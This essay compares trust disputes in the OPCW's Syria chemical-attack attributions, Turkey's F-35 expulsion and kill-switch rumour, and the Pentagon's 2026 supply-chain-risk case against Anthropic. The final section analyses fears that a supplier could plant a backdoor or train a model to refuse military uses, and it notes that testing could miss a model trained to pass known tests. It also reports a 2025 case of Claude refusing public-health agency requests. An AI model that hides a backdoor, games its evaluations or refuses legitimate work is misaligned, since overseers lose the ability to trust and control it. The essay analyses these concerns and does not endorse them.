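The attacks varied in scale. Al-Bab (2020) quotes the team's finding that the last sarin bomb at Ltamenah affected at least 60 people. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syrian Air Force May Have Dropped Chlorine Bomb On Town* reports that about a dozen needed treatment at Saraqib. The Marea report shows that the team did not always blame Damascus, but this is only modest evidence of impartiality, because no member state had any reason to defend Islamic State.

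### The Douma report

In April 2018 Syrian forces, with Russian support, were fighting to retake Douma, a besieged town near Damascus. Talks with the rebel group that held it broke down on 6 April. The next evening, reports spread of a gas attack on two apartment buildings, and the rebels negotiated their surrender a few hours later. The Fact-Finding Mission could not visit the buildings until 21 April. It found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, but it had no authority to name a culprit.

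Syria and Russia maintained that armed groups had staged the attack with Western help. Oñate (2023), in *Briefing to the Members of the United Nations Security Council*, described how the identification team, which Oñate headed, tested that claim along with three others:

- An aircraft dropped chemical weapons.
- Someone brought prepared chemical weapons to the buildings and used them there.
- Someone launched or spread the chemicals in another way.
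- There was no chemical attack, and someone added chemicals to a site of conventional bombing in order to blame one side.

The work took two years. The team reviewed more than 19,000 files and 66 witness statements, consulted ten experts, and assessed results from 70 samples.

Chlorine gas reacts with the materials it touches and leaves chlorinated compounds behind. The team focused on compounds with no natural source and found them where gas escaping from the two cylinders would have left them. Wood in the basement of one building had the same chemical fingerprint as wood from a bed in the other. Neither household bleach nor pesticide could explain the pattern. A hoaxer would have had to reproduce the right concentrations throughout two buildings without knowing where inspectors would take samples.

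The team also considered whether the victims had died elsewhere. Verified videos showed no wounds typical of bombing. The stiffness of the bodies that rescuers carried out in the early hours of 8 April indicated that the people had been dead for no more than about 9 to 16 hours. Two independent models of how the gas spread matched witnesses' accounts of how quickly they fell ill. Chlorine is heavier than air, so the usual advice in a chemical attack is to move upstairs. Some of the dead had done this, but the cylinder was releasing its gas from the roof.

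The damage to the cylinders was consistent with a fall from an aircraft rather than placement by hand. Both had metal frames designed for pushing them out of a cargo bay. Fourteen witnesses helped place the attack between 19:10 and 19:38, when flight observers saw at least five Mi-8/17 helicopters circling over the city.

The team found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter, flying from Dumayr airbase under the control of a unit called the Tiger Forces, dropped both cylinders. One burst on a roof, and its gas killed 43 people the team could name, 19 of them children. The other fell into an empty apartment and leaked slowly.

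This finding is strong largely because the evidence is varied. A witness may lie and a laboratory may make a mistake, but the same error is unlikely to affect all of the chemistry, the damage to the metal and the flight observations. C has nothing comparable in the power-grid project, where the only evidence is that a model misbehaved once.

Syria refused to answer the team's requests, and the team drew no conclusion from the refusal. This is a good rule for a consortium to copy, because an innocent member may refuse in order to protect secrets. But it also lets a guilty member refuse to cooperate without worsening the finding against it.

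Syria also controlled important evidence. In 2021 it told the OPCW that an Israeli air strike had destroyed both Douma cylinders, as Al-Bab (2021) reported. The team was still investigating, and if Syria's account was true, nobody could examine the cylinders again.

A complaint about the earlier Fact-Finding Mission also remains unresolved. Transcend Media Service's *‘Highly Protected’*, a fiercely critical article, says that toxicologists consulted in June 2018 ruled out chlorine as the cause of death, and that the mission's 2019 report left the meeting out. The identification team later gave data on 55 people to a toxicologist not involved in the earlier work, and found the victims' symptoms consistent with chlorine. This is a reasonable reply to the medical doubt, but it does not explain why the mission would have omitted an unwelcome opinion.

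### Russia's objections

Russia's most basic objection is that the OPCW has no right to name culprits. The 2018 decision relies on an article of the convention that requires the members' conference to oversee the treaty, promote its purpose and review compliance. Russia considers the decision beyond the conference's legal powers (*ultra vires*). Its representative, Vladimir Tarabrin, repeated the objection to the Executive Council in October 2025, according to TASS's *OPCW has no right to identify users of chemical weapons* (2025), and added that the decision concerned only Syria.

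Tarabrin was right that the team's mandate is limited to Syria. But the same decision allows any member investigating an attack on its own territory to ask for expert help in identifying the perpetrators (OPCW, *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3*, 2026). The wider legal complaint has some force, because Syria joined an organisation that could say whether an attack had happened, and five years later a majority gave the organisation the power to say who was responsible. The majority's reading of the treaty is defensible, since it is hard to review compliance without asking who broke the rules, but it rests on a broadly worded clause. A consortium could avoid this argument by writing the power of attribution into its founding agreement, before anyone knows who will be accused.

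The objections about evidence appear in the Russian Federation's *Analysis of the Report by the Investigation and Identification Team* (2021), which deals with Saraqib. Russia correctly pointed out that the team had never been to the town. The main reason is that Syria refused to let the team into the country. Syria therefore has little standing to complain that the investigators worked from a distance, but its refusal doesn't make the remaining evidence any better.

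Russia's point about custody is stronger. The White Helmets, a rescue organisation that Russia calls hostile to the Syrian government, collected the Saraqib samples on 5 February 2018 and gave them to the OPCW two weeks later. Russia said that neither OPCW report documented how the group had handled the samples in between. The OPCW had to trust one side's supporters for that period. The Douma evidence is better on custody because OPCW inspectors obtained 69 samples on their own visit, although they arrived two weeks after the attack.

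Some of the team's other sources also favored one side in the war. The Syrian Network for Human Rights, which documents abuses in the war, welcomed the team's latest finding against "the Assad regime" in a statement that called the group a primary source for all the team's reports (SNHR, 2026). Investigators can use such sources but should give more weight to physical evidence that the sources could not easily have faked.

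Saraqib also shows how an objection can lead to better evidence. Russia argued that the cylinder could not have corroded so heavily by the morning after the attack. For the fifth report, the team commissioned a study of brass, the metal in the cylinder's valve. The study found that only chlorine gas would produce the red-brown colour seen on the valve in early photographs. It does not settle the question of rust on the steel. The team also never established why the samples contained traces related to sarin, another point Russia raised.

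Russia also treated the phrase "reasonable grounds to believe" as a sign that the findings were vague. The phrase leaves room for doubt, but because the team states its standard, governments can judge how far to rely on a finding. The team has also declined to go beyond its evidence. In the Kafr Zeita case, it received recordings said to be of the helicopter pilot talking to flight control but could not verify them, and it did not reach a firm conclusion on who had ordered the attack.

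The last of Russia's complaints is sound. The team did not name its experts, so outsiders could not judge their qualifications or look for conflicts of interest. For Kafr Zeita, it reported using nine independent experts from three regions, but those details are still not enough to check their competence.

### The penalty

In July 2020, after the first report, the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining chemical weapons and the sites behind the Ltamenah attacks, and to resolve the gaps in its original declaration. Syria did none of this. In April 2021 the members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend some of Syria's rights, according to the Oman Observer. Syria, Russia, China and Iran were among those that voted against.

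The OPCW suspended Syria's vote, a penalty it had never imposed on a member. Reuters' *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) calls the suspension largely symbolic, though it sent a political signal. The suspension left all of Syria's duties in force, whereas expulsion might have given Damascus an excuse to stop admitting inspectors altogether.

The suspension did not make Syria cooperate. Nearly two years later, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council that efforts to clarify Syria's declaration had again made no progress, according to UN News' *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian Government was behind deadly chlorine gas attack*. The dispute did not break up the organisation either, and Russia was still arguing its case inside the Executive Council in 2025. Leaving would have gained Syria little, because a 2013 Security Council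 resolution also required it to give up its chemical weapons.

### After the change of government

President Bashar al-Assad fled Syria on 8 December 2024. Two months later the new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, promised the OPCW full access, and a member of the identification team entered the country for the first time. Full access would give investigators a rare chance to check a disputed accusation against the accused state's own files, staff and storerooms.

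Assad's government declared 26 sites connected with chemical weapons, but inspectors now have information on more than 100 others that may have been involved, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). Former weapons experts told inspectors more about what the old government had concealed. In May 2026, inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets and thousands of pages of documents. Some of the rockets were of the type used in the 2013 Ghouta attack, according to UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

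These discoveries are very strong evidence that Syria's declaration was false, as the OPCW had said for years, but weaker evidence about who carried out particular attacks. Four of the six incidents for which the team blamed Syria involved only chlorine, an ordinary industrial chemical. A hidden store of bombs and rockets does not show who dropped a chlorine cylinder on Douma.

The Kafr Zeita report is a closer test, because the new government gave the team official documents about the attack. The team still did not visit the town, partly for security reasons, and its experts thought a visit nine years later would reveal little. The team did have the cylinder, which the OPCW had held since April 2017. One expert judged from the damage that it had hit the ground at 120 metres a second, and another simulated more than 40,000 drops to see which aircraft could have produced that speed. The cylinder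 could have fallen from a helicopter at more than 550 metres or a plane at no more than 150 metres, and twenty witnesses had seen or heard a helicopter.

The team then considered 13 airbases within range. Rebels held six of them but had no crewed aircraft, and satellite images, witnesses and military experts helped to narrow the others down to Hama airbase. Russia also flew Mi-8/17 helicopters in Syria. According to witnesses and documents, Syria controlled the helicopters at Hama, but the team excluded Russia partly because it had found no evidence of Russian involvement. The team also noted that the attack fitted a pattern of attacks it had attributed to Syria. A suspect's record is relevant, but if one of the earlier findings was wrong, relying on it could repeat the mistake.

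The team had a good answer to the claim that rebels staged this attack. The cylinder was inside a metal frame with three fins, a design that nobody had documented before and that Syrian forces used repeatedly in later attacks. Someone trying to incriminate the Syrian army in 2016 would probably have copied a weapon it was already known to use.

The change of government was a biased test, however, because the new rulers came to power through the armed opposition, which Assad and Russia had accused of staging attacks. They have strong reason to release documents that incriminate Assad and little reason to look for evidence of a hoax. The lack of such evidence since 2024 is therefore only weak evidence against a hoax. The bombs and rockets are harder to dismiss because inspectors could examine them directly.

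New leaders can also lose evidence. In early 2026, Syria began investigating the disappearance of 75 undeclared cylinders from a site near Aleppo. Arab News' *Secrecy, mines and Israeli strikes complicate removal of Assad-era chemical weapons* describes other obstacles to the search.

The OPCW's Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July 2026, according to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria’s Institutional Rights*. Under the 2021 decision, Syria was to regain its rights only after it had completed everything the Council had demanded, and by May 2026 it had completed none of the measures. But in November 2025 the members had changed the procedure so that the Council could consider partial progress. This was sensible, because the government they had punished was gone and its successor was helping to find the weapons. By September Syria had destroyed at least 42 aerial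 bombs, the first such destruction since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026).

Syria has since given the OPCW about 100,000 documents on the old weapons programme, the state news agency reported in October (Jeles, 2026, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program*). If they include flight records or orders from the days of the attacks, they could provide a far more direct test of the findings on Douma and Saraqib than the discovery of old bombs has.

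## The F-35: Turkey's expulsion and the fear of a kill switch

The United States removed Turkey from the F-35 fighter programme in 2019 because Turkey had bought a Russian air defence system that might learn to recognise the aircraft. It did not claim that Turkey had leaked anything. In 2025 the United States itself came under suspicion, when several of its allies asked whether it could disable the F-35s it had sold them.

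### Who pays, who builds and who holds the code

The F-35 is a stealth fighter, a jet that radar has trouble detecting. The United States leads the consortium that developed it, and seven other countries are partners, according to *F-35 Sustainment* (2026), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Other countries only buy the jet. Lockheed Martin, its American manufacturer, counted 20 countries in the programme in March 2025.

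The F-35 partner countries have real power over how costs are divided. Nearly 100 rules govern the division, and a departure from any rule needs the consent of every participant it affects. Companies in many of the partner countries make parts for the jet, and its operators share a pool of spares.

Control over the technology is much less equal. The jet runs on more than eight million lines of source code. Britain and Israel come closest to having access to it, according to The Aviationist's *Dutch Defence Secretary Boldly Claims F-35 Software Could Be ‘Jailbroken’* (2026). The British company BAE Systems wrote some of the code, and Israel may modify parts of its own version. Britain asked for its own laboratory to reprogram its jets, but Washington refused in 2009. TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* quotes the aviation writer Bill Sweetman as saying that the Americans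 expected their partners to assume the United States would always act in good faith.

### Why Washington expelled Turkey

Turkey was an original member of the F-35 consortium. It bought the S-400 from Russia, a system that combines radars with missiles that can shoot down aircraft such as the F-35. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Sets Date to Begin 'Unwinding' Turkey From F-35 Program* (2019), the Pentagon's acquisition chief, Ellen Lord, explained that an S-400 near F-35s for long enough could collect data on how they appear on its radar. Russia might then obtain the data and use it against every member's jets.

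Turkey could have caused this harm even while acting honestly, for example if Russian technicians copied the data while servicing the equipment. A promise of good faith from Ankara was therefore of limited use.

In April 2019 Turkey's foreign minister, Mevlüt Çavuşoğlu, proposed a joint technical working group to examine the problem. Turkey also insisted that it would not connect the S-400 to NATO's networks. According to Al-Monitor (2019), a Pentagon spokesman replied that a working group was not "a path the US is even considering". A month later the US government told Al-Monitor that its concerns "cannot be mitigated".

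Turkey repeated the offer in July and said the group could include NATO. The Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Press Release Regarding the U.S.’s removing of Turkey from F35 Program* (2019) calls the alleged danger baseless and complains that Washington left the proposal unanswered, but Washington had refused it in April. Turkey still had a fair complaint about procedure, because Washington had declined to let anyone else examine the technical case.

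The group probably could not have settled the matter. The obvious experiment, pointing an S-400 at an F-35, would have produced the data that Washington wanted to keep from Russia. The group could have used calculations instead, and it might have proposed keeping the two systems far apart, but no study could have established whom Turkey would allow near its radars ten years later.

The Pentagon gradually increased the pressure on Turkey. In June 2019 it threatened to send Turkish pilots home by 31 July, left Turkey out of a meeting of programme executives and kept revising the governing documents without it. Lord said that none of these steps was irreversible and that Turkey could stay if it gave up the S-400. Another official suggested that Turkey could send "a good signal" by stopping the training in Russia.

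Turkey went ahead with the purchase. On 17 July the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on Turkey's Decision* (2019) said that the F-35 could not coexist with "a Russian intelligence collection platform". Lord said the other partners were "aligned" with the decision to expel Turkey, according to Bianet's *Pentagon and White House Have Announced*.

### What the expulsion cost

Turkish companies made 937 parts for the F-35, including parts of the landing gear and the centre fuselage, and were the only suppliers of about 400 of them. Ellen Lord, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, put the cost of finding new suppliers at $500 million to $600 million, according to Defense One's *Ejecting Turkey from the F-35 Effort* (2019). The ten Turkish manufacturers stood to lose most of the roughly $9 billion of work they had expected. Turkey had also ordered 30 jets, and the United States blocked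 their delivery, including those Turkey had already paid for.

The Pentagon planned to replace the Turkish suppliers by March 2020. That May, GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2020) found that the programme had new sources for 1,005 parts, but production of 15 key parts was still too slow. BloombergQuint's *F-35 Part Shortage Grows as GAO Flags Risk of Turkey’s Exit* reported that Turkish companies were to keep supplying parts until about 2022 to avoid delays.

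The United States kept buying Turkish parts and installing them in its most advanced fighter for almost three years after expelling Turkey from the F-35 program. That would have been reckless if it had suspected Turkey of tampering. It kept the jets away from the S-400 because it feared that the system's radar could be used to gather information about them.

Turkey was the only maker of 400 F-35 parts, but this did not protect it from expulsion, because the programme could pay other suppliers to make them. The $600 million bill was small beside the $1.6 trillion that the Pentagon expects to spend on sustaining its own F-35s over their lifetime. Suppose a leak of radar data would have cost the members $60 billion in lost military value, a figure invented for illustration. Spending $600 million to prevent the leak would have been worthwhile if its probability was above 1 per cent. This calculation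 leaves out the damage to relations with Turkey, which is harder to estimate. NASA, by contrast, could not have bought a substitute for the Russian segment of the International Space Station within a few months.

### Turkey's way back

Turkey has since been developing its own fighter, the Kaan, which first flew in 2024. It might have done so without the expulsion, just as China would probably have built BeiDou without its exclusion from Galileo. Turkey still depends on the United States, because current versions of the Kaan use American engines. In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly notified Congress of a possible sale of about 80 more engines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Turkey (Türkiye)* (2026). Nine members of Congress backed a resolution to block the sale.

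A December 2019 US law bars Turkey from receiving F-35s. The administration can waive the ban if it certifies that Turkey no longer has the S-400, has given credible assurances that it will not reacquire the system, and has bought no other Russian equipment that would endanger the jet. A year later, the United States imposed sanctions on Turkey's defence procurement agency.

The first condition is easier to meet than a demand to prove innocence. Turkey could never show that Russia would learn nothing from an S-400 on Turkish soil, but it can remove the system and let others check that it is gone. On 1 December 2026, President Trump said that Turkey had agreed to do this. Two days later, Turkish defence officials said only that talks on the F-35 and the sanctions would continue, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Defense officials*.

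Neither government has named a destination for the S-400s. Satam (2026), in *Turkey Could Rejoin F-35 Program After Agreeing to Give Up S-400s*, cites reports that they could go to the United Arab Emirates, which also wants to buy F-35s. Such a transfer would satisfy the law on Turkey but could recreate the original problem there.

### The kill-switch rumour

In March 2025, after the United States abruptly cut off military aid and intelligence to Ukraine, news outlets in Belgium, Switzerland, Germany and Britain began asking whether the F-35 had a kill switch, a hidden function that would let the Americans disable it remotely. The rumour predated the crisis, and nobody had produced evidence for it. Some people online claimed that the jet's software contained a backdoor.

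Belgium's chief of defence, General Frederik Vansina, said on 5 March that "we have no indication that this is possible". Two days later the Swiss defence ministry said more firmly that no one could block the aircraft by interfering with its electronics from outside. Lockheed Martin, which built the jet, then relied on these two statements when answering journalists, although Belgium and Switzerland had less access to the jet's code than Britain or Israel.

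The Pentagon office that runs the programme at first spoke only of its commitment to its partners, but on 18 March it said, "There is no kill switch."

The denial is probably true, but Washington would have said the same thing if a switch existed. Most buyers could not check, because they did not have the source code. The Aviationist's *The F-35 ‘Kill Switch’* (2025) points out that American policy also forbids foreign operators from running independent tests outside the continental United States. Full access to the code would have helped, but Britain's inspectors had trouble even matching Huawei's source code to the software in its equipment. A later update could also add a switch to a jet that had none.

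### Why Washington would not need a switch

The United States can already cripple most foreign F-35 fleets by ending its support. TWZ explains that many of the jet's electronic components come in sealed boxes, which operators must send to designated facilities for repair. The stealth coating needs special equipment. Software updates pass through an American-run network that also handles maintenance and orders for parts.

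The jet also depends on mission data files, which describe the radars and missiles it may meet. It uses them to identify threats and to find the route where an enemy is least likely to detect it. Most countries have their files prepared in the United States under American rules. During a war, the files need rapid and frequent updates.

TWZ expects a fleet without American support to quickly start becoming unusable. The Aviationist thinks the jets would remain flyable but be much harder to maintain. Both expect their value in combat to fall sharply. American experience supports the more pessimistic view. GAO found that the share of time in which US F-35s could perform at least one of their missions fell from 67 per cent in 2021 to 44 per cent in 2025. Spare parts were scarce, and some new jets arrived unfit for missions because of software delays. A country with no American support would presumably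 do worse.

These shortages also create suspicion, because a partner whose parts arrive late may be unable to tell whether Washington is pressuring it or is short of parts.

Washington can already do so much openly that it has less reason to hide a kill switch. A switch would work faster than open measures, which might matter if a former ally were about to attack. But its discovery could ruin American arms exports, and an enemy that found it might use it too. The buyers' dependence is therefore a reason to doubt the rumour, although it still leaves them vulnerable.

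Buyers can at least see this kind of dependence and bargain over it before they sign. Israel negotiated the right to operate outside the American network, install its own software and do its own heavy maintenance, though it still needs parts from abroad. Other countries can stockpile spares, which would delay the effects of a cutoff. Members of an AI consortium would be similarly dependent if they could use the model only through one partner's servers. That partner could cut them off without any backdoor, and they couldn't tell whether it would by inspecting the weights.

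In February 2026 the Dutch state secretary for defence, Gijs Tuinman, told a podcast that "you can jailbreak an F-35 just like an iPhone", meaning that an operator could make the jet accept software its maker had not approved. He gave no details, and outsiders cannot verify the claim. Trevithick (2026), in *F-35 Software Could Be Jailbreaked Like An iPhone*, objects that altered software would not replace the missing parts and could itself provoke a cut-off.

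A member of parliament asked the government whether this was technically possible. In Boswijk (2026), *Beantwoording schriftelijke vragen van het lid Van Houwelingen*, Tuinman's successor did not answer yes or no, but said that the remark concerned a very unlikely and undesirable situation and that Dutch support for the F-35 was undiminished. The answer may have been diplomatic, but Washington still could not easily check the claim about its partner's intentions and abilities.

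### What the buyers did

Canada signed a contract for 88 jets in 2023, but on 16 March 2025 its defence minister said it was looking at alternatives. By October 2026 it was committed to buying only 16, according to Buckby's *Canada Signed an Agreement to Buy 88 Lockheed Martin F-35A Fighter Jets* (2026). By the end of that month it had received its first two and was still reviewing the full purchase, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada still reviewing F-35 purchase* (2026).

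Suspicion of a hidden switch explains little of Canada's doubts about the F-35. Trump had threatened Canada with tariffs and repeatedly suggested that it become the 51st American state. Canada's procurement chief, a former fighter pilot, had called the F-35 unaffordable. Buckby (2026) reported in *Sorry, F-35* that the Swedish company Saab was offering as many as 10,000 Canadian jobs if Canada bought at least 40 of its Gripen fighters. Saab and its Canadian partner CAE also promised that critical mission information would stay under Canadian control, according to Ritchie (2026) in *Saab says pilot training will take place in Canada*. That promise addresses the fear of depending on Washington, but the jobs would appeal to Canada even if it trusted Washington completely.

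Portugal, which had not ordered the jet, also expressed doubts in March 2025. Its defence minister, Nuno Melo, worried that the Americans might limit "use, maintenance, components", which they could do without a secret switch. An article on Lockheed Martin's website attributes the allies' unease mainly to the political and economic uncertainty that Trump had caused, and says the rumour gave them an excuse to express it. Lockheed has an interest in that explanation, but Melo's words and Canada's quarrels with Washington support it.

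Some of those urging countries to drop the F-35 stood to gain if they did. President Emmanuel Macron wanted F-35 buyers to be offered the French Rafale instead, and a labour representative at the German arm of Airbus called on Berlin to cancel its planned purchase of 35 F-35s. These interests are a reason to give their warnings less weight as evidence of a hidden switch, though they don't make the worry about dependence wrong.

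Leaving the programme is also difficult. Justin Bronk, an air power specialist at the British think tank RUSI, estimated that Britain would need a decade and vast investment to build a credible force without the F-35. Turkey has good reason to fear an American cut-off because it has already suffered one, yet its defence minister told the Pentagon in late 2026 that it wanted to rejoin the programme and buy all 100 jets it originally planned, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump says US will supply F-35 jets to Türkiye*.

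## The Pentagon and Anthropic: two courts on one suspicion

In March 2026, the Pentagon labelled the American AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts, whereas no court reviewed the US government's reasons for expelling Turkey from the F-35 programme. Both courts considered the same suspicion, that a supplier might change or disable an AI model the military relied on. A federal judge in California struck down the label in August, and a month later an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel one.

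### Two limits on military use

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024, and the Pentagon later got a version built for national security work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how far the Pentagon trusted the company at first. After 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon cleared Anthropic to support top-secret projects, and in July 2025 it gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

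Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that lawmakers had not foreseen what AI could do when they wrote existing surveillance law. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

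On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's new name for the Secretary of Defense), gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused two days later. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation and told all military contractors to end their business with the company.

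Hegseth signed the paperwork on 3 March under two statutes. One is section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, which Congress passed in 2010 to keep sabotaged equipment out of the Pentagon's national security systems. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Lawfare, a legal affairs website, found only one publicly reported use of either power before this dispute. The day after Hegseth signed, Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Anthropic, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

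### What the Pentagon feared

Michael had set out the Pentagon's case in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He warned of "a black box controlled by a hostile party" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought the Pentagon had crossed one of its red lines.

Two incidents had added to Michael's distrust. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the appeals court's opinion at length, says that media reports linked the question to the capture of Venezuela's president,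 Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

The fear would remain without these incidents, because the military will keep needing new versions of an opaque model and Anthropic trains each of them. Anthropic openly trains Claude to follow values the company has chosen, and it had just told the Pentagon that it could not in good conscience agree to certain uses. It might train a new version to refuse those uses and sincerely believe that this made the model better. The Pentagon might discover the change only when Claude refused to work during an attack.

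Even a well-meaning supplier can cause a refusal by accident. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic worked out a fix. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects to the operational uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. The worry is reasonable whatever one thinks of Anthropic's motives.

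### What Anthropic could disprove

Anthropic answered the memo with sworn statements about how it delivers Claude. It hands over a finished model and afterwards cannot access, alter or shut it down. The model's weights do not change in use. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model, and the Pentagon decides whether and when to install it. Before installation, the Pentagon and the cloud companies that host Claude test the new model with requests that imitate real tasks. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests.

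The government produced no evidence against this account and changed its argument. On 17 March Michael warned that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the danger in new versions, and the government's lawyers eventually said that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern". Anthropic had rebutted the kill-switch fear far more convincingly than Lockheed Martin did for the F-35, largely because Claude ran on systems that Anthropic did not control.

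The evidence about testing is weaker. The government offered nothing to contradict the claim that existing tests could catch a planted weakness, so the California judge, Rita Lin, accepted it. But such tests can easily miss a backdoor, and a supplier that knew roughly what the testers would ask could train a model to pass. The Pentagon could have made a serious technical argument about future versions of Claude, but it would have applied equally to Anthropic's competitors. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

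A buyer who can't properly inspect a product has to rely on trust in the supplier, and is right to ask who made it. But Anthropic's open refusal is poor evidence that it would tamper with Claude in secret. A company planning sabotage would do better to sign the Pentagon's terms, keep the contract and avoid attention. The refusal does show that Anthropic will put some of its principles above a customer's wishes, which could affect how it trains the next model, and that it was willing to say so at the risk of losing the business.

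Signing the contract would not have cleared Anthropic of suspicion either. The government told the court that the company could secretly alter a model in advance, whatever the contract said.

### Two definitions of a supply chain risk

The two courts applied different statutes, with definitions that look alike but differ in a few important words.

| | California court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
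|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 | FASCSA, section 4713 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" a system |
| Is bad intent necessary? | Yes | No |
| Evidence of a risk | No articulable basis to expect sabotage | "Ample support" |
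| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld by two votes to one |

Lin interpreted "subvert" in light of the words before it and concluded that Congress had meant covert acts by hostile parties, whereas Anthropic had stated its position openly. Lin found nothing connecting a dispute over contract terms and one executive's question to a plan to sabotage Claude. Lin wrote that a supplier does not become an adversary of the United States by asking probing questions or stubbornly insisting on its terms.

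The D.C. Circuit, which has exclusive authority over challenges under FASCSA, gave "manipulate" a neutral meaning. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, defined it as skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" as declining to allow something. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) reports these definitions in a critical analysis of the ruling. CCIA is a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Under these definitions, a company that trains a model not to do something the Pentagon wants is manipulating the model to deny a function. Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", though he did not doubt that the company had "noble intentions".

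The majority therefore did not find that Anthropic had tampered with Claude or planned to. Katsas's definition covers even restrictions a supplier announces in advance. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" a change to Claude's design that would stop it performing national security functions. The absence of a kill switch did not help Anthropic, because the company shapes each new version and the Pentagon cannot use systems "trapped in amber".

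Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Henderson read "manipulate" much as Lin had read "subvert", and concluded that the law covered "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", not a contractor's honest enforcement of a restriction the government disliked. Henderson warned that under the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an entry in a database of civil rights cases, says that Henderson thought Anthropic did fit the definition. This appears to be a mistake, since Henderson takes the opposite view in the passages of the dissent that CCIA and Bot Mutiny quote.

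FASCSA's wording gives the majority some support, because Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where it had written "an adversary" in 2010. But that change only broadens who can be a culprit, and doesn't settle whether they must act in bad faith. Henderson's reading fits better with the other items on the list, which are mostly things only an enemy would do, but the majority's reading better protects a military that needs its software to work and may not care why it stopped.

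The government had told the D.C. Circuit that the two designations were distinct actions, as MLex reported in *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). The judges agreed and said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. The different statutes therefore explain much of the difference in outcome, but not why the courts also disagreed about the government's motives and Anthropic's right to a hearing.

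### How far the judges deferred

Lin accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but found very little reasoning to defer to. Michael had written the memo one business day after Hegseth announced the designation. The Pentagon's own rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael oversaw research and engineering and was negotiating the contract at the same time. Section 3252 also required Hegseth to determine that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and the record contained only a bare statement that none was. An obvious alternative was to stop buying Claude. Anthropic had offered to help with that, and Lin left the Pentagon free to do it.

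The D.C. Circuit was much more reluctant to second-guess the Pentagon. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial management of the military's AI supply during a war, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing. Lin had treated opacity as a reason not to single out Anthropic, since all AI models are opaque. Katsas and Rao suggested that opacity combined with distrust of the supplier might be enough to justify the designation.

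In September the majority also accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" without first examining every use of Claude by the Pentagon's main contractors. The exit calculation in the invented power-grid project partly supports this, since a failure in battle could be disastrous. But if the replacement model is just as opaque, switching makes the Pentagon safer only to the extent that the new supplier is more trustworthy than Anthropic.

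A designation also harms a supplier more than an ordinary decision to buy elsewhere, because other customers take it as an accusation. More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic to express fear, confusion or doubt about working with it. Like A in the power-grid project, they had little information beyond the accusation. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures, including Hegseth's order to contractors, would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

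### Whose motives mattered

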